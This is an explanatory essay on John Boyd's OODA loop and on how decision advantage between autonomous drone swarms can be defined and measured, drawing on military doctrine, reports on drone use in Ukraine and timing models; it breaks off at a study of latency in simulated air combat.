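# Decision advantage between autonomous swarms: what it means to be inside an adversary's OODA loop, and how it is modelled

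## Boyd's loop, command and control, and what counts as a swarm

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how a person or an organisation makes decisions in a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and later a colonel in the United States Air Force, developed it from the 1970s onwards. He argued that a side gains by "getting inside" its opponent's loop, which means acting to change the situation again before the opponent has dealt with the previous change. This benefit is called decision advantage, meaning a side's ability to make and carry out sound decisions before its opponent can respond effectively. Boyd had pilots and armies in mind, but much of the current interest is in groups of autonomous drones, where software takes over some or all of the four steps and one group might have to gain decision advantage over another.

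### From air combat to a theory of conflict

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew briefly in Korea at the end of the war. He then spent six years studying and teaching aerial tactics at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. His biographer, Grant Hammond, writes in the introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) that Boyd had a standing 40-dollar bet at the school that he could start with any challenger on his tail and outmanoeuvre him in under 40 seconds, and that he never lost. With the mathematician Tom Christie, he later developed energy–manoeuvrability theory, a method for comparing what different fighters can do at each speed, altitude and g-force, and he applied it to the design of the F-15 and F-16.

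Boyd concluded from this work that a fighter should be able to lose and regain energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot can switch to a new manoeuvre before the other pilot has adjusted to the last one. He called these switches fast transients.

After retiring in 1975, Boyd applied the idea to war in general. During design work on the A-10 attack aircraft, he had sat in on discussions with German tank commanders and dive-bomber pilots of the Second World War, and his colleague Pierre Sprey told him to look into the infiltration tactics of the First World War, from which the blitzkrieg had grown. Boyd read backwards from there to Sun Tzu. The result was *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he first gave in 1976 and gradually expanded from ninety minutes to more than four hours. On an early slide, Boyd moves from fast transients to tempo (the rate at which a side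 acts effectively, relative to its opponent) and then to something "better yet", getting inside the adversary's "time cycle or loop".

His examples on the next slide are the German campaign of 1940, the F-86 against the MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976. He chose all three knowing they were victories, so they illustrate the idea but do not test it. The analogy with a dogfight, where each side has one pilot and one loop, also leaves out a difference that matters for swarms, since an army contains thousands of people who each observe and decide.

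Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces Boyd's influence through the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982, the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989 and the network-centric warfare of the 1990s, which aimed to speed up decisions by linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Boyd published almost nothing. He left slides, which he revised after talking to each audience, and Hammond has seen 19 versions of the full set. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, complained that readers often reduce the slides to "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

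### The four steps, as a circle and as Boyd drew them

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, a 1996 manual that the Corps still lists as current, gives a plain account of the steps in the OODA loop. A side observes by taking in information about its own condition, its surroundings and the enemy. It orients by turning that information into a coherent picture, using estimates, assumptions and judgement to work out what the situation means. It then decides on a response, which may be an instant reaction or a deliberate plan. It acts by carrying out that choice, which in an organisation includes passing on the orders and checking the results. The action changes the situation, so the side has to observe again. A decision cycle is one pass from an observation to the action based on it.

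The manual shows the steps as the simple circle that most people know. Richards (2018), in *Boyd's OODA Loop (It's Not What You Think)*, calls the circle a popular misconception and notes that Boyd's only sketch of the loop looks quite different.

The circular version of the loop has some basis in what Boyd once said. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that he was using the expression by the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was, and that as late as 1989 he still described it as a straight sequence of four steps. He first sketched the loop in his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, which *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates to 28 June 1995. The U.S. Marine Corps published its circle in a manual the following year, and the manual's notes credited Boyd's older briefings.

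In the sketch, observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of one's own dealings with the environment. It feeds orientation, which has five elements that all act on one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis (taking ideas apart and recombining them). Orientation feeds decision, which Boyd labels a hypothesis, and decision feeds action, which he labels a test. Feedback from both returns to observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action.

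Those last arrows change the model a good deal. The arrow to observation means that people look where their existing picture tells them to look, so they can miss evidence that would correct a wrong picture. On slides from 1987, before he had drawn the loop, Boyd called orientation its most important part because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. The arrow to action means that a well-prepared person can respond with no separate moment of decision. One good example from the U.S. Marine Corps manual is immediate-action drills, which Marines practise until they can carry them out by reflex. The decision step in such a response can't be timed because it doesn't happen separately.

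### Command and control

Boyd treated the OODA loop and the command-and-control loop as the same thing, so getting inside one means getting inside the other. The U.S. Marine Corps defines command and control as the means by which a commander recognises what needs doing and sees to it that others do it. In the traditional view, both command and control work from the top down, with the commander giving orders and subordinates being "under control". The Marines instead treat command as the exercise of authority and control as feedback, the flow of information that shows the commander how far the situation still is from the goal. In this sense, a force is in control when its actions keep adjusting to events, even if headquarters doesn't direct every move. The Marine Corps manual adds that any organisation with several decision-makers has several loops running at once, at different speeds.

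Boyd went further and came to dislike the term "command and control". He wrote that command should visibly shape what people do, while control should assess it without interfering. He then noticed that the words don't mean this, since to control is normally to restrain, and proposed "appreciation and leadership" instead. He thought that institutions responded to every failure of command by adding more sensors, communications and computers. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share varied experiences and come to see things in similar ways, so that they could coordinate with fewer messages and less delay.

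Drones that run copies of the same program interpret information by the same rules from the start, without years of shared training. But Boyd also warned that harmony without variety makes a force rigid and predictable, and identical copies are especially prone to this.

### One drone, then several

A drone surveying a field observes through a camera, motion sensors and reports on its own battery. It orients when its software estimates where it is and labels what the camera shows. The map, the training images and the rules for combining readings are rough counterparts to Boyd's culture and experience, and the designers fixed nearly all of them before take-off. Raska worries about orientation, arguing that opaque algorithms trained on past data may make sense of events faster but still add new confusion. The drone decides when its software picks the next stretch to fly, or sends it home because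 interference has cut the link. It acts through its motors. Between two such decisions, the motors correct for gusts many times without a new choice of plan, which is close to what Boyd's direct arrow from orientation to action describes.

When six drones survey the same field, one strip each, each drone has its own loop and sees only its own strip. For the group to respond to what one drone finds, that drone has to send its observation to the others, and the message takes time and may not arrive. Orientation then also includes merging reports that differ in age and may contradict each other. Two drones may report the same tree from different angles, for example, and the software has to match both reports to one tree.

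Suppose the fourth drone goes silent. The others must first work out whether it has crashed or its radio is jammed, which look the same to them. A central computer can then divide the fourth drone's strip among them, but the group then depends on its link to that computer. Alternatively, the drones can divide the strip themselves, using a rule that stops two of them from taking the same piece and leaving another uncovered. The group acts only after the strip is divided, and its members may not start at the same time.

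A group of drones has work to do that a single drone does not, nearly all of it communicating and reaching agreement, so even fast drones can easily be slow as a group. The phrase "the swarm's OODA loop" is therefore ambiguous. It may refer to the loop of one vehicle, of the group, or of the group together with the person supervising it.

### What makes a group a swarm

From here on, a swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another, with little or no human control of each vehicle. A group can meet one of these conditions without the other.

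Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (2026), published by the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, distinguishes three kinds of drone group. A hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, which needs no pilots but does not coordinate. Drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating may look like a swarm from the ground, but all their coordination was done during planning. Drones that exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group come much closer to being a swarm. To these one can add a fourth kind, the mass of individually piloted drones, in which only the pilots coordinate. Adding drones to such a force means adding pilots, and its decision cycle is a human one.

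Most of the confusion comes from an arrangement between the piloted mass and the swarm, in which one operator runs several vehicles through a single interface. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes a version that carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. One of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month. The system saves labour, but it does not require the drones to share what they see or to swap tasks.

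### How far swarms had got by late 2026

Two accounts from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *NATO Drones*, a September article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fink and Westlake (2026) state that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Robert Tollast writes that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

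Most of the conflict is about the word. Fink and Westlake mean one operator supervising several drones that navigate, exchange information and divide tasks even under jamming, with software helping to pick the drone best placed to continue and a human approving any attack. Tollast calls the current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" and keeps swarming for collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations on their own. (He is not wholly consistent, since he also suggests treating "swarm" as a name for whatever lets one person control many platforms.)

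Some disagreement about the facts remains, because drones that divide tasks among themselves under jamming would partly meet Tollast's stricter test. Fink and Westlake report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That number counts missions in which the software played some part, whether or not several drones coordinated. Fink and Westlake disclose that they develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

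In Militarnyi, Veselov credits Swarmer's system with elements of real swarm behaviour. The operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones distribute roles, adjust routes and react to losses without a separate order for each step. But he describes small groups of three, eight or even twenty-five vehicles, and concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has used true swarms at scale. He classes Russian raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones as mass attacks rather than swarms, because each drone generally keeps to its assigned route and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets in flight. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, used 117 drones. Tollast calls it "swarm-like" because of its autopilot and machine-vision software. Veselov says that it was not a swarm and that eighteen months of preparation were decisive.

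Other reports fit this picture of small groups and loose use of the word "swarm". Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns five bomber drones to one operator to save manpower. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), based on the American news agency's article, describes a company demonstration in Maryland that also used five drones. The operator picked five spots on an image of an old tank and pressed one button, and five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. The company sells this as a swarm, although the operator divided the targets, which a swarm should do for itself. The Cipher Brief cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun to deploy AI-powered swarms, which is compatible with Veselov's account if the groups are small.

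Larger numbers have been reported, but they count vehicles per controller and don't measure how much the vehicles do for one another. RUSI's commentary cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. In 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School ran 50 from one ground station. In late 2016, an F-18 released 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration. Tollast puts the number that one operator can control today at 100.

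American planning is ahead of battlefield practice. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that swarms could restore the offensive now that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, if commanders pair them with a clear operational concept. He considers possible American operations in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. Coordinated groups in the war in Ukraine still number in the tens at most, so the war offers no record of two large swarms trying to out-decide each other. Claims about how such a contest would go rest on theory, simulation or small experiments.

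## What being inside the adversary's cycle can mean

When people say that one side, Blue, is inside the decision cycle of the other, Red, they may mean any of four things. Blue may decide more often than Red (a higher rate), respond to events sooner (a shorter latency), be further along in its current cycle (a phase lead), or have made Red's picture of events wrong (disorientation). A swarm can have one of these advantages without the others, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the rest.

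### Four claims and how to check them

Rate is the easiest to check, because anyone with timestamped logs from both sides can count the decisions each completes per minute. Choosing what to count is harder. A survey drone may recompute its route ten times a second and get the same result each time because its camera has sent nothing new. A fair count includes only full cycles, in which the drone takes in a new observation and then acts on it.

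To measure latency, a tester needs an event with a known time. The tester might put an obstacle in the swarm's path and time how long the drones take to do something they would not otherwise have done. A high decision rate doesn't guarantee a short latency, because a side can start new cycles before it has finished the old ones. Suppose Blue takes a camera image every second and acts on each one five seconds later, after processing and sharing it. Red takes an image, spends three seconds on it, acts, and then takes another. Blue decides three times as often as Red, but its average latency is longer. Blue's next image comes half a second after an event on average, so Blue responds after 5.5 seconds. Red's next image comes 1.5 seconds after the event on average, and Red acts three seconds later, for a total of 4.5 seconds.

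A side has a phase lead when it is further through its cycle than its opponent at a given moment. Blue has one, for example, if it is choosing a response while Red is still working out what it has seen. To show this, an observer needs both sides' logs on one clock, with the start and end of every cycle marked. The lead lasts only if both sides cycle at the same rate. If their rates differ, one snapshot isn't enough, because the gap keeps changing, as it does between two runners lapping a track at different speeds.

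Even a lasting lead helps only if the contest rewards acting first more than knowing the opponent's latest move. Suppose both sides have three-second cycles and Blue runs one second ahead. Blue always acts one second before Red, so it wins any race for something that only one side can have. But each side looks again as soon as it has acted, so Red looks one second after each Blue action, while Blue looks two seconds after each Red action. Red therefore sees its opponent's latest move sooner than Blue does.

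Disorientation differs from delay in that Red's picture of the situation was never right, rather than right but out of date. In a simulation, an analyst can compare where Red's software places Blue's vehicles with where they really are. To separate error from delay, the analyst can freeze the situation and give Red as much time as it needs. If Red then corrects its picture, it was only slow. The analyst cannot read a real opponent's estimates and has to infer disorientation from behaviour, such as vehicles heading for a place where there was never anything to find. Faulty software can produce the same behaviour, so the analyst also needs to know how Red behaves when Blue is not interfering.

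These distinctions matter even for Boyd's own example of the F-86 and the MiG-15. According to INFORMS, Boyd found that differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training could not explain the F-86's success in Korea. He attributed it to the cockpit, which gave the pilot a wider view of where the opponent was and where he might go next. On this explanation, the F-86 pilot saw changes sooner and understood them better, but need not have made more decisions per minute.

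### A two-second side against a three-second side

A timeline is the simplest way to show what a side gains from a faster cycle. In this example, Blue's cycle takes two seconds and Red's takes three, and both start at time zero. Each side observes at the start of its cycle, acts at the end, and immediately observes again. Only their actions change the situation.

| Time of action | Side | Observation it rests on | Opponent's action in between |
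|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Blue | 0 s | None |
| 3 s | Red | 0 s | Blue, at 2 s |
| 4 s | Blue | 2 s | Red, at 3 s |
| 6 s | Blue | 4 s | None |
| 6 s | Red | 3 s | Blue, at 4 s |

Blue acts during both of Red's cycles, so both of Red's actions respond to a situation that no longer exists. This is what most people mean by getting inside a loop. But Red also acts during one of Blue's three cycles, so Blue's action at four seconds is out of date as well. The faster side is always inside its opponent's cycle, but the slower side is sometimes inside the faster side's cycle too.

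Starting both sides at the same moment understates how often Red overtakes Blue's decisions, because Red's second action then falls at exactly six seconds, on the boundary between two Blue cycles, where it does no harm. If Red starts half a second later, it acts at 3.5, 6.5, 9.5 seconds and so on, always inside a Blue cycle. Blue completes three cycles for every two of Red's, so Red now overtakes two of every three Blue decisions. In general, if the starting times are unrelated, the share of the faster side's decisions that the slower side overtakes is the faster side's cycle time divided by the slower side's, which here is two thirds. Blue would have to be ten times as fast as Red to reduce that share to a tenth.

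The late start also shows that a faster cycle does not always mean a faster answer. Suppose an event occurs 0.1 seconds after Blue has looked. Blue misses it, looks again at two seconds and acts at four. Red starts at half a second, sees the event at once and acts at 3.5 seconds. Over many events at random times, Blue's average latency is three seconds and Red's is 4.5, but Red could easily be faster in one trial or a handful.

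The timeline also doesn't show what effect the actions have. An outdated action may still be a good one. If Red decides to fly north and Blue's latest move doesn't change whether north is the right direction, the delay hasn't hurt Red. The number of overtaken decisions is therefore an upper limit on how often speed could have mattered, and the effect of each delay has to be measured separately.

### Official definitions of tempo

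Tempo is the usual military word for this kind of advantage. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, defines it as "the consistent ability to operate quickly", which is a claim about rate. It adds that only speed relative to the enemy matters, and that no force can sustain high speed indefinitely, so combat tends to alternate between fast and slow. A rate measured over a short burst is therefore weak evidence of superior tempo.

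The Marines also make a stronger claim. They want to set a pace at which the enemy's reactions come "increasingly late", until events overwhelm the enemy. A note on the definition of tempo traces this idea to Boyd, who argued that the side with the consistently faster cycle gains an advantage that grows with every cycle. This claim about latency does not hold in the timeline above, where the pattern repeats every six seconds and Red is no later in the tenth minute than in the first.

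For Red to fall further and further behind, something has to accumulate. One possibility is a queue. Suppose Red must deal with every Blue action separately and in order, at three seconds each, while Blue produces a new one every two seconds. Red finishes answering the first Blue action three seconds after it happens. Each later answer takes a second longer than the one before, so the thirtieth comes 32 seconds late. If Red instead ignores the backlog and responds only to the latest situation, its delay never grows. A human staff with a pile of reports may well behave like the queue. A drone's software may do so too, but its designers can also have it throw away old observations, and then speed alone gives Blue no growing advantage. (Red could still fall behind for other reasons, such as losing vehicles.)

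Elsewhere in *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps makes a claim about disorientation. It defines surprise as a disoriented state that follows an unexpected event and weakens the enemy's ability to resist, and it describes several ways to cause it. Deception gives the enemy a clear but false picture. Ambiguity leaves the enemy preparing for too many possibilities to be ready for any, and stealth hides the action. Only deception produces the false picture required by the strict sense of the fourth claim. The Marine Corps also counts it as surprise when the enemy notices an action too late to react effectively, which is again a matter of latency. The final aim is "panic and paralysis". Software does not panic, so the nearest equivalent in a swarm would be drones that keep replanning or cannot agree on who does what.

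The U.S. Marine Corps' companion manual on tactics, *MCDP 1-3*, applies the same thinking to vehicle repair. A repair team that takes two days to return a vehicle to action is slower, in its effect on the enemy, than one that does it overnight. Speed here is the time from damage to repair, which is again latency, although the section is about creating tempo.

The UK Ministry of Defence's edition of *AJP-01*, NATO's top-level doctrine, defines tempo more broadly, as the rate of action relative to another "audience", NATO's word for any group whose behaviour matters to the outcome. Tempo depends on the quality of decisions as well as their speed. A force can also gain tempo by slowing the opponent's cycle instead of speeding up its own. In the timeline, if Blue's interference stretched Red's cycle from three seconds to six, Red would overtake only a third of Blue's decisions instead of two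 thirds.

NATO lists tempo alongside other ways to hold the initiative, most of which correspond to the remaining claims. Pre-emption means acting before the opponent does, which is what a phase lead offers in a race. Surprise confuses the opponent and disrupts its decisions. Simultaneity means presenting so many threats at once that the opponent can't set priorities, which could increase its latency and distort its picture. NATO warns against using these methods in isolation, since they reinforce one another. This is reasonable advice for a commander, but it makes analysis harder, because a win by a side that used all of them doesn't show which one worked. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, the newer manual for running a campaign, refers readers back to *AJP-01* for these principles and repeats the aim of adapting more quickly than hostile actors.

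### Decision advantage in American strategy

"Decision advantage" is a newer and vaguer term. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), a plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the US armed services, uses it throughout but never defines it. It comes closest when it says that a commander's cycle should run faster relative to the adversary's, so that US forces can "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". That could refer to rate or latency.

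The Department of Defense wants senior leaders to approve authority in advance, to take effect when particular events occur, so that a commander need not ask permission at that point. This reduces latency but doesn't change the rate of decisions. The department also wants commanders to predict what an adversary intends. A correct prediction could give them a phase lead, because they could start preparing a response before the adversary moved. The department's stated aims don't include disorienting the adversary, and its concern with accuracy is about the American picture of the situation.

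The US Air Force has a formal definition of decision advantage, which Brian Price of the Air Command and Staff College quotes from doctrine of November 2021. It is the product of understanding the situation, exchanging information reliably, and making and communicating decisions, by keeping an advantage in every domain. The definition doesn't mention time or an opponent, so a force could meet it without being faster than anyone. Price proposes changing it to take account of initiative. This would at least bring in the opponent, because initiative in Marine Corps doctrine means dictating the terms of a conflict so that the enemy has to respond.

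The most recent department-wide document puts speed first, but mostly the speed of developing and fielding software. This AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, issued in January, includes the principle "speed wins" and treats cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". The department wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, feedback from operators within days, and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. One project is to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

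These are claims about rate and latency, on a scale of hours to months. A force could update its drones' software every week and still field a swarm that takes ten seconds to respond to an obstacle. The accompanying announcement, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, makes the link to combat decisions by saying that the aim of matching the pace of private AI companies is to keep "decision superiority on the battlefield". Faster updates may well help, for example by removing a weakness that the enemy has learnt to exploit, but neither text gives evidence of how much. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* states an ambition to "out-think, out-maneuver, and out-pace any adversary", and only the last of these is necessarily about time.

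*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), an August paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, partly explains why speed might not be enough. It argues that the situation keeps changing during a decision cycle, whatever either side does, so an observation may be out of date before the action is complete. In this account, decision advantage depends on both how fast a side completes its cycle and how well its understanding still matches the situation when it acts. A side can fail by acting quickly on a single observation, or by deciding so slowly and carefully that the opportunity passes.

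The timeline above has no such movement, because nothing happens in it unless Blue or Red acts. When a swarm maps a wildfire, however, the fire front advances while the drones are still agreeing on who should cover it, so the mismatch depends on the speed of the fire as well as the speed of the drones. If two sides were competing in a fast fire, both might be out of date nearly all the time. In a slow fire, a one-second difference between them might not matter at all.

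Murray and colleagues write about cognitive warfare, which attempts to influence what people believe and how they decide. The changing environment they describe consists of beliefs, relationships and information flows. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment and no unit for measuring how well understanding matches the situation. Their idea is easier to test on a swarm, because an experimenter can log the software's estimate of the situation when it acted and compare it with the truth. That comparison would also detect disorientation, although it would not show whether the opponent caused the error or the situation changed on its own.

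### Is there a loop to get inside?

The British military writer Jim Storr rejects the idea of an OODA loop. He argues that observation and action are continuous, since forces keep observing while they act and keep acting while they decide. If he is right, it makes no sense to speak of being inside an adversary's loop.

Storr is right about much of what a drone does, such as correcting for gusts. When a drone's camera and motors run all the time, nobody can say how far through its cycle it is. A phase lead over it therefore has no meaning, and its rate of decisions depends on what the analyst chooses to count. The timeline, however, depends heavily on the assumption Storr attacks. If Red could keep watching after time zero, it would see Blue's action at two seconds and might still change its own before three seconds.

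Latency and disorientation are still meaningful even if everything runs continuously. Some time passes between an event and the first action that answers it, and a tester can measure that time without identifying a loop. A drone's picture can also be wrong however often the drone refreshes it. Some of a swarm's work, though, does come in rounds. If news arrives after drones have agreed how to divide up a lost member's area, for example, they cannot account for it until the next round. Storr's objection therefore applies to some levels of a swarm and not others, and anyone who claims a phase lead should be able to identify the process that repeats.

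Boyd's defenders, such as Chet Richards, answer that the circle was never his theory, and the direct arrows in Boyd's own sketch do allow for action without a separate decision. INFORMS draws heavily on the main scholarly study of Boyd, *Science, Strategy and War* (2007) by the Dutch air force officer Frans Osinga, for its summary of his ideas. According to that summary, Boyd knew that making bad decisions quickly is no advantage. A side cannot make consistently good decisions while the situation keeps evolving, so it needs to evolve with the situation. The "short OODA loop" is then the ability to recognise change and adapt to it sooner than the opponent.

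This is a fair defence of Boyd, but if the steps run together and the advantage lies in adapting, then "inside the loop" is a metaphor, and counting cycles per minute doesn't test it. The defence also doesn't cover models that give each agent a position in a repeating cycle. Modellers who use them have to answer Storr's objection directly, by showing that the agents being modelled do work in rounds.

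### Does the idea survive beyond a duel?

An article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, raises a different problem. A dogfight has one loop on each side, but a larger force has many interdependent loops. This gives it more points at which to fail and makes it unclear whose loop an opponent would be inside. The article is mainly concerned with strategic command, but the objection applies equally to swarms.

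Suppose each side in the earlier timeline has ten drones with scattered starting times, and the cycles are still two seconds for Blue and three for Red. About fifteen Blue actions now take place during each Red drone's cycle, and six or seven Red actions during each Blue drone's cycle. Almost every decision on both sides is out of date in some respect, so the share of overtaken decisions no longer separates the sides as it did in the duel. The analyst instead needs to know which of those actions affect the drone that is deciding. If each drone has to respond to only one opponent, the contest is ten separate duels and the earlier calculation still applies. If any drone's move can affect any other, cycle times mean little without a model of which drones affect which.

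One reply from Boyd's work is that the target in a group is the connections between its members. INFORMS describes one of his briefings, *The Strategic Game of ? and ?*, in which the missing words are "interaction" and "isolation". A side should keep up its contacts with those who will cooperate and cut its opponent off from such contacts. The Marines likewise aim to break the enemy's ability to fight as a coordinated whole, even if many of its parts remain untouched. This version of the idea does scale, and it gives an observer something to look for in a swarm, such as two drones going to the same task while another task goes undone. But it is a claim about coordination, which a side could disrupt by jamming radios without having any advantage in speed.

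JAPCC also objects that the idea of outpacing an adversary's loop assumes the adversary decides the way we do. The timeline makes this assumption by giving both sides the same kind of cycle and having each respond to the other. Drones on fixed routes, as in most of the Shahed raids on Ukraine, have no decision cycle in flight and don't respond to the defenders. Their operators made the decisions before launch, so nothing a defending swarm does in the air will make the drones hesitate or choose badly. The defenders still need to respond quickly because the drones are on their way, but they can't do it by getting inside the drones' cycle.

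## Measuring a decision cycle and the cost of delay

In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a NATO conference paper, Blaha notes that Boyd often called tempo a key part of the OODA loop but left it out of his diagram, and that later versions added delays explicitly. To compare two swarms, an analyst has to assign a time to each part of the cycle and then work out how much a longer time harms performance.

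### Adding up the parts

The simplest approach is to add up the time each step takes. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, do this with a formula for the shortest possible cycle:

T ≥ 4x + c + d + e

T is the time for the whole cycle, x the time to pass information on once, c the time to make a decision, d the time to deploy and e the time to engage. Lu and colleagues equivalently write each of these as one divided by a rate. The sum includes x four times because every step involves an information exchange. A real cycle can take longer than the sum, for example if a radio has to resend a message.

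If x is 0.2 seconds, c is 0.5, d is 1 and e is 0.5, the cycle takes at least 2.8 seconds. Software that decided instantly would save half a second, or 18%. Halving the exchange time would save nearly as much, 0.4 seconds. Deployment takes longest, and it depends mostly on how fast the vehicles can move.

Lu and colleagues did not test the formula against measured times. In their simulation of a tank battle, they set the times for orienting and deciding by hand, and gave the side with fewer tanks longer ones, assuming it needs more thought. The formula also has no separate term for the sensor, and its term c covers both making sense of the data and choosing a response. For a drone, it is more useful to separate sensing, processing, communication, decision and movement.

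### Ten decisions a second on old data

The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before it. The steps usually overlap in a drone, and timing each one shows which are worth shortening.

Suppose one drone's camera takes 0.05 seconds to capture an image, its software takes 0.15 seconds to find the objects in it, and its radio takes 0.3 seconds to send the result to a second drone. The second drone decides in 0.05 seconds and needs another 0.25 seconds to change course, so the full cycle takes 0.8 seconds. If the camera waited for each cycle to finish before taking the next image, the pair would complete 1.25 cycles per second. But the camera can take a new image every 0.1 seconds while earlier ones are still being processed or acted on. The second drone then decides ten times a second, each time using data that are half a second old.

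Raising the rate of images and decisions barely reduces latency here. The average wait for the next image adds 0.05 seconds, which makes the average latency 0.85 seconds. At twenty images and decisions a second, the average latency would be 0.825 seconds, an improvement of 3%. Halving the radio delay would reduce it to 0.7 seconds with no change in the decision rate.

The simulated swarm in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) has the same property. Each drone recalculates its movement every 10 milliseconds, but the drones share one radio channel in 5-millisecond turns. In a swarm of 25, a neighbour's reported position can be 0.125 seconds old before the next report replaces it. In a swarm of 100, it can be 0.5 seconds old, although each drone still makes 100 decisions a second.

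To measure latency in such a system, a tester needs a timestamp on each observation that stays with the data until the drone acts.

### Loops inside loops

Large swarms also have nested decision cycles of very different lengths. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer framework in which each layer has its own OODA loop. In the bottom layer, each swarm processes its own sensor data and responds immediately. The middle layer, called the edge, combines reports from several swarms into a regional picture and coordinates those swarms. The top layer, called the cloud, combines the regional pictures and plans the whole mission.

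The main example is radio frequency use. A swarm that detects something abnormal first responds on its own and reports to the edge. The edge updates its regional picture and sends adjustments down to the swarms and up to the cloud. The cloud then revises its overall frequency allocation and sends it back down through the layers.

Limited bandwidth, interference and broken connections delay messages on the links between layers. The cloud adds more delay because it processes reports in batches. If it ran a batch every ten seconds, for example, a report would wait five seconds on average before processing began. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing this delay with predictive caching, or preparing data before anyone asks for it.

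In a swarm with layered control, latency depends on which layer makes the decision. The swarm may avoid an obstacle in a fraction of a second but need many seconds to move to another region. The gap was especially wide in *SkySim* (2026), a simulator in which a language model turns written commands into positions for a swarm. Planning took 34 to 50 seconds on average, depending on the number of drones, while a local safety filter ran 20 times a second, completing 680 to 1,000 cycles per plan.

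A slow outer loop can still be useful. Jia and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 15 drones searching a 100-by-100-metre square for moving targets. A three-layer arrangement found targets sooner and more often than arrangements with one or two layers. They attribute this to better information from the cloud's wider view. They did not vary the delay between layers or include an opponent trying to exploit it.

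### Prediction in place of speed

How much a delay matters depends partly on how much the situation changes in the meantime. A target moving at 30 metres per second is 15 metres from its reported position after half a second. If the drone also has the target's velocity, it can extrapolate the target's position, assuming constant speed and direction. The remaining error comes only from changes in velocity. If the target starts accelerating at 20 m/s² just after the observation, the error after half a second is ½ × 20 × 0.5², or 2.5 metres.

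Without prediction, the drone would need data only 0.083 seconds old to locate a target moving steadily at 30 metres per second to within 2.5 metres. Extrapolation therefore improves accuracy about as much as cutting the delay to a sixth. A slower swarm with a good model of its target's movement can track the target more accurately than a faster swarm without one.

Extrapolation works best for short delays, because the error from acceleration grows with the square of the time. If the target brakes at 20 m/s², the error is 0.1 metres after a tenth of a second and 10 metres after a full second. After 1.5 seconds the target has stopped, 22.5 metres from its reported position. The extrapolated position is 45 metres from the reported one, so the two are equally wrong. If the target then stays where it is, extrapolation becomes worse than using the old report, because its error keeps growing while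 the error in the reported position stays at 22.5 metres.

The drone also has to estimate velocity from imperfect measurements. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had each simulated drone predict where its neighbours were. When each drone fitted a straight line through a neighbour's last four reported positions, the swarm tolerated delays 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as it did without prediction. When each drone used only the last two positions, the result was worse than with no prediction, because small errors in two positions close together in time produce a large error in speed.

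Results for prediction among teammates in a swarm are likely to be too optimistic for a contest, because an opponent, unlike a teammate, may be trying to be hard to predict. Boyd's fast transients, which are sudden switches from one manoeuvre to another, are the sort of movement that makes extrapolation fail.

### Fighter pilots with delayed controls

The most direct evidence of how much worse a side fights when it is delayed comes from tests on people, as position errors don't measure this. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, recruited 29 American fighter pilots for a virtual-reality simulator and added a delay between their controls and the aircraft. He was studying remotely piloted fighters, whose pilots may be thousands of miles away on a satellite link.

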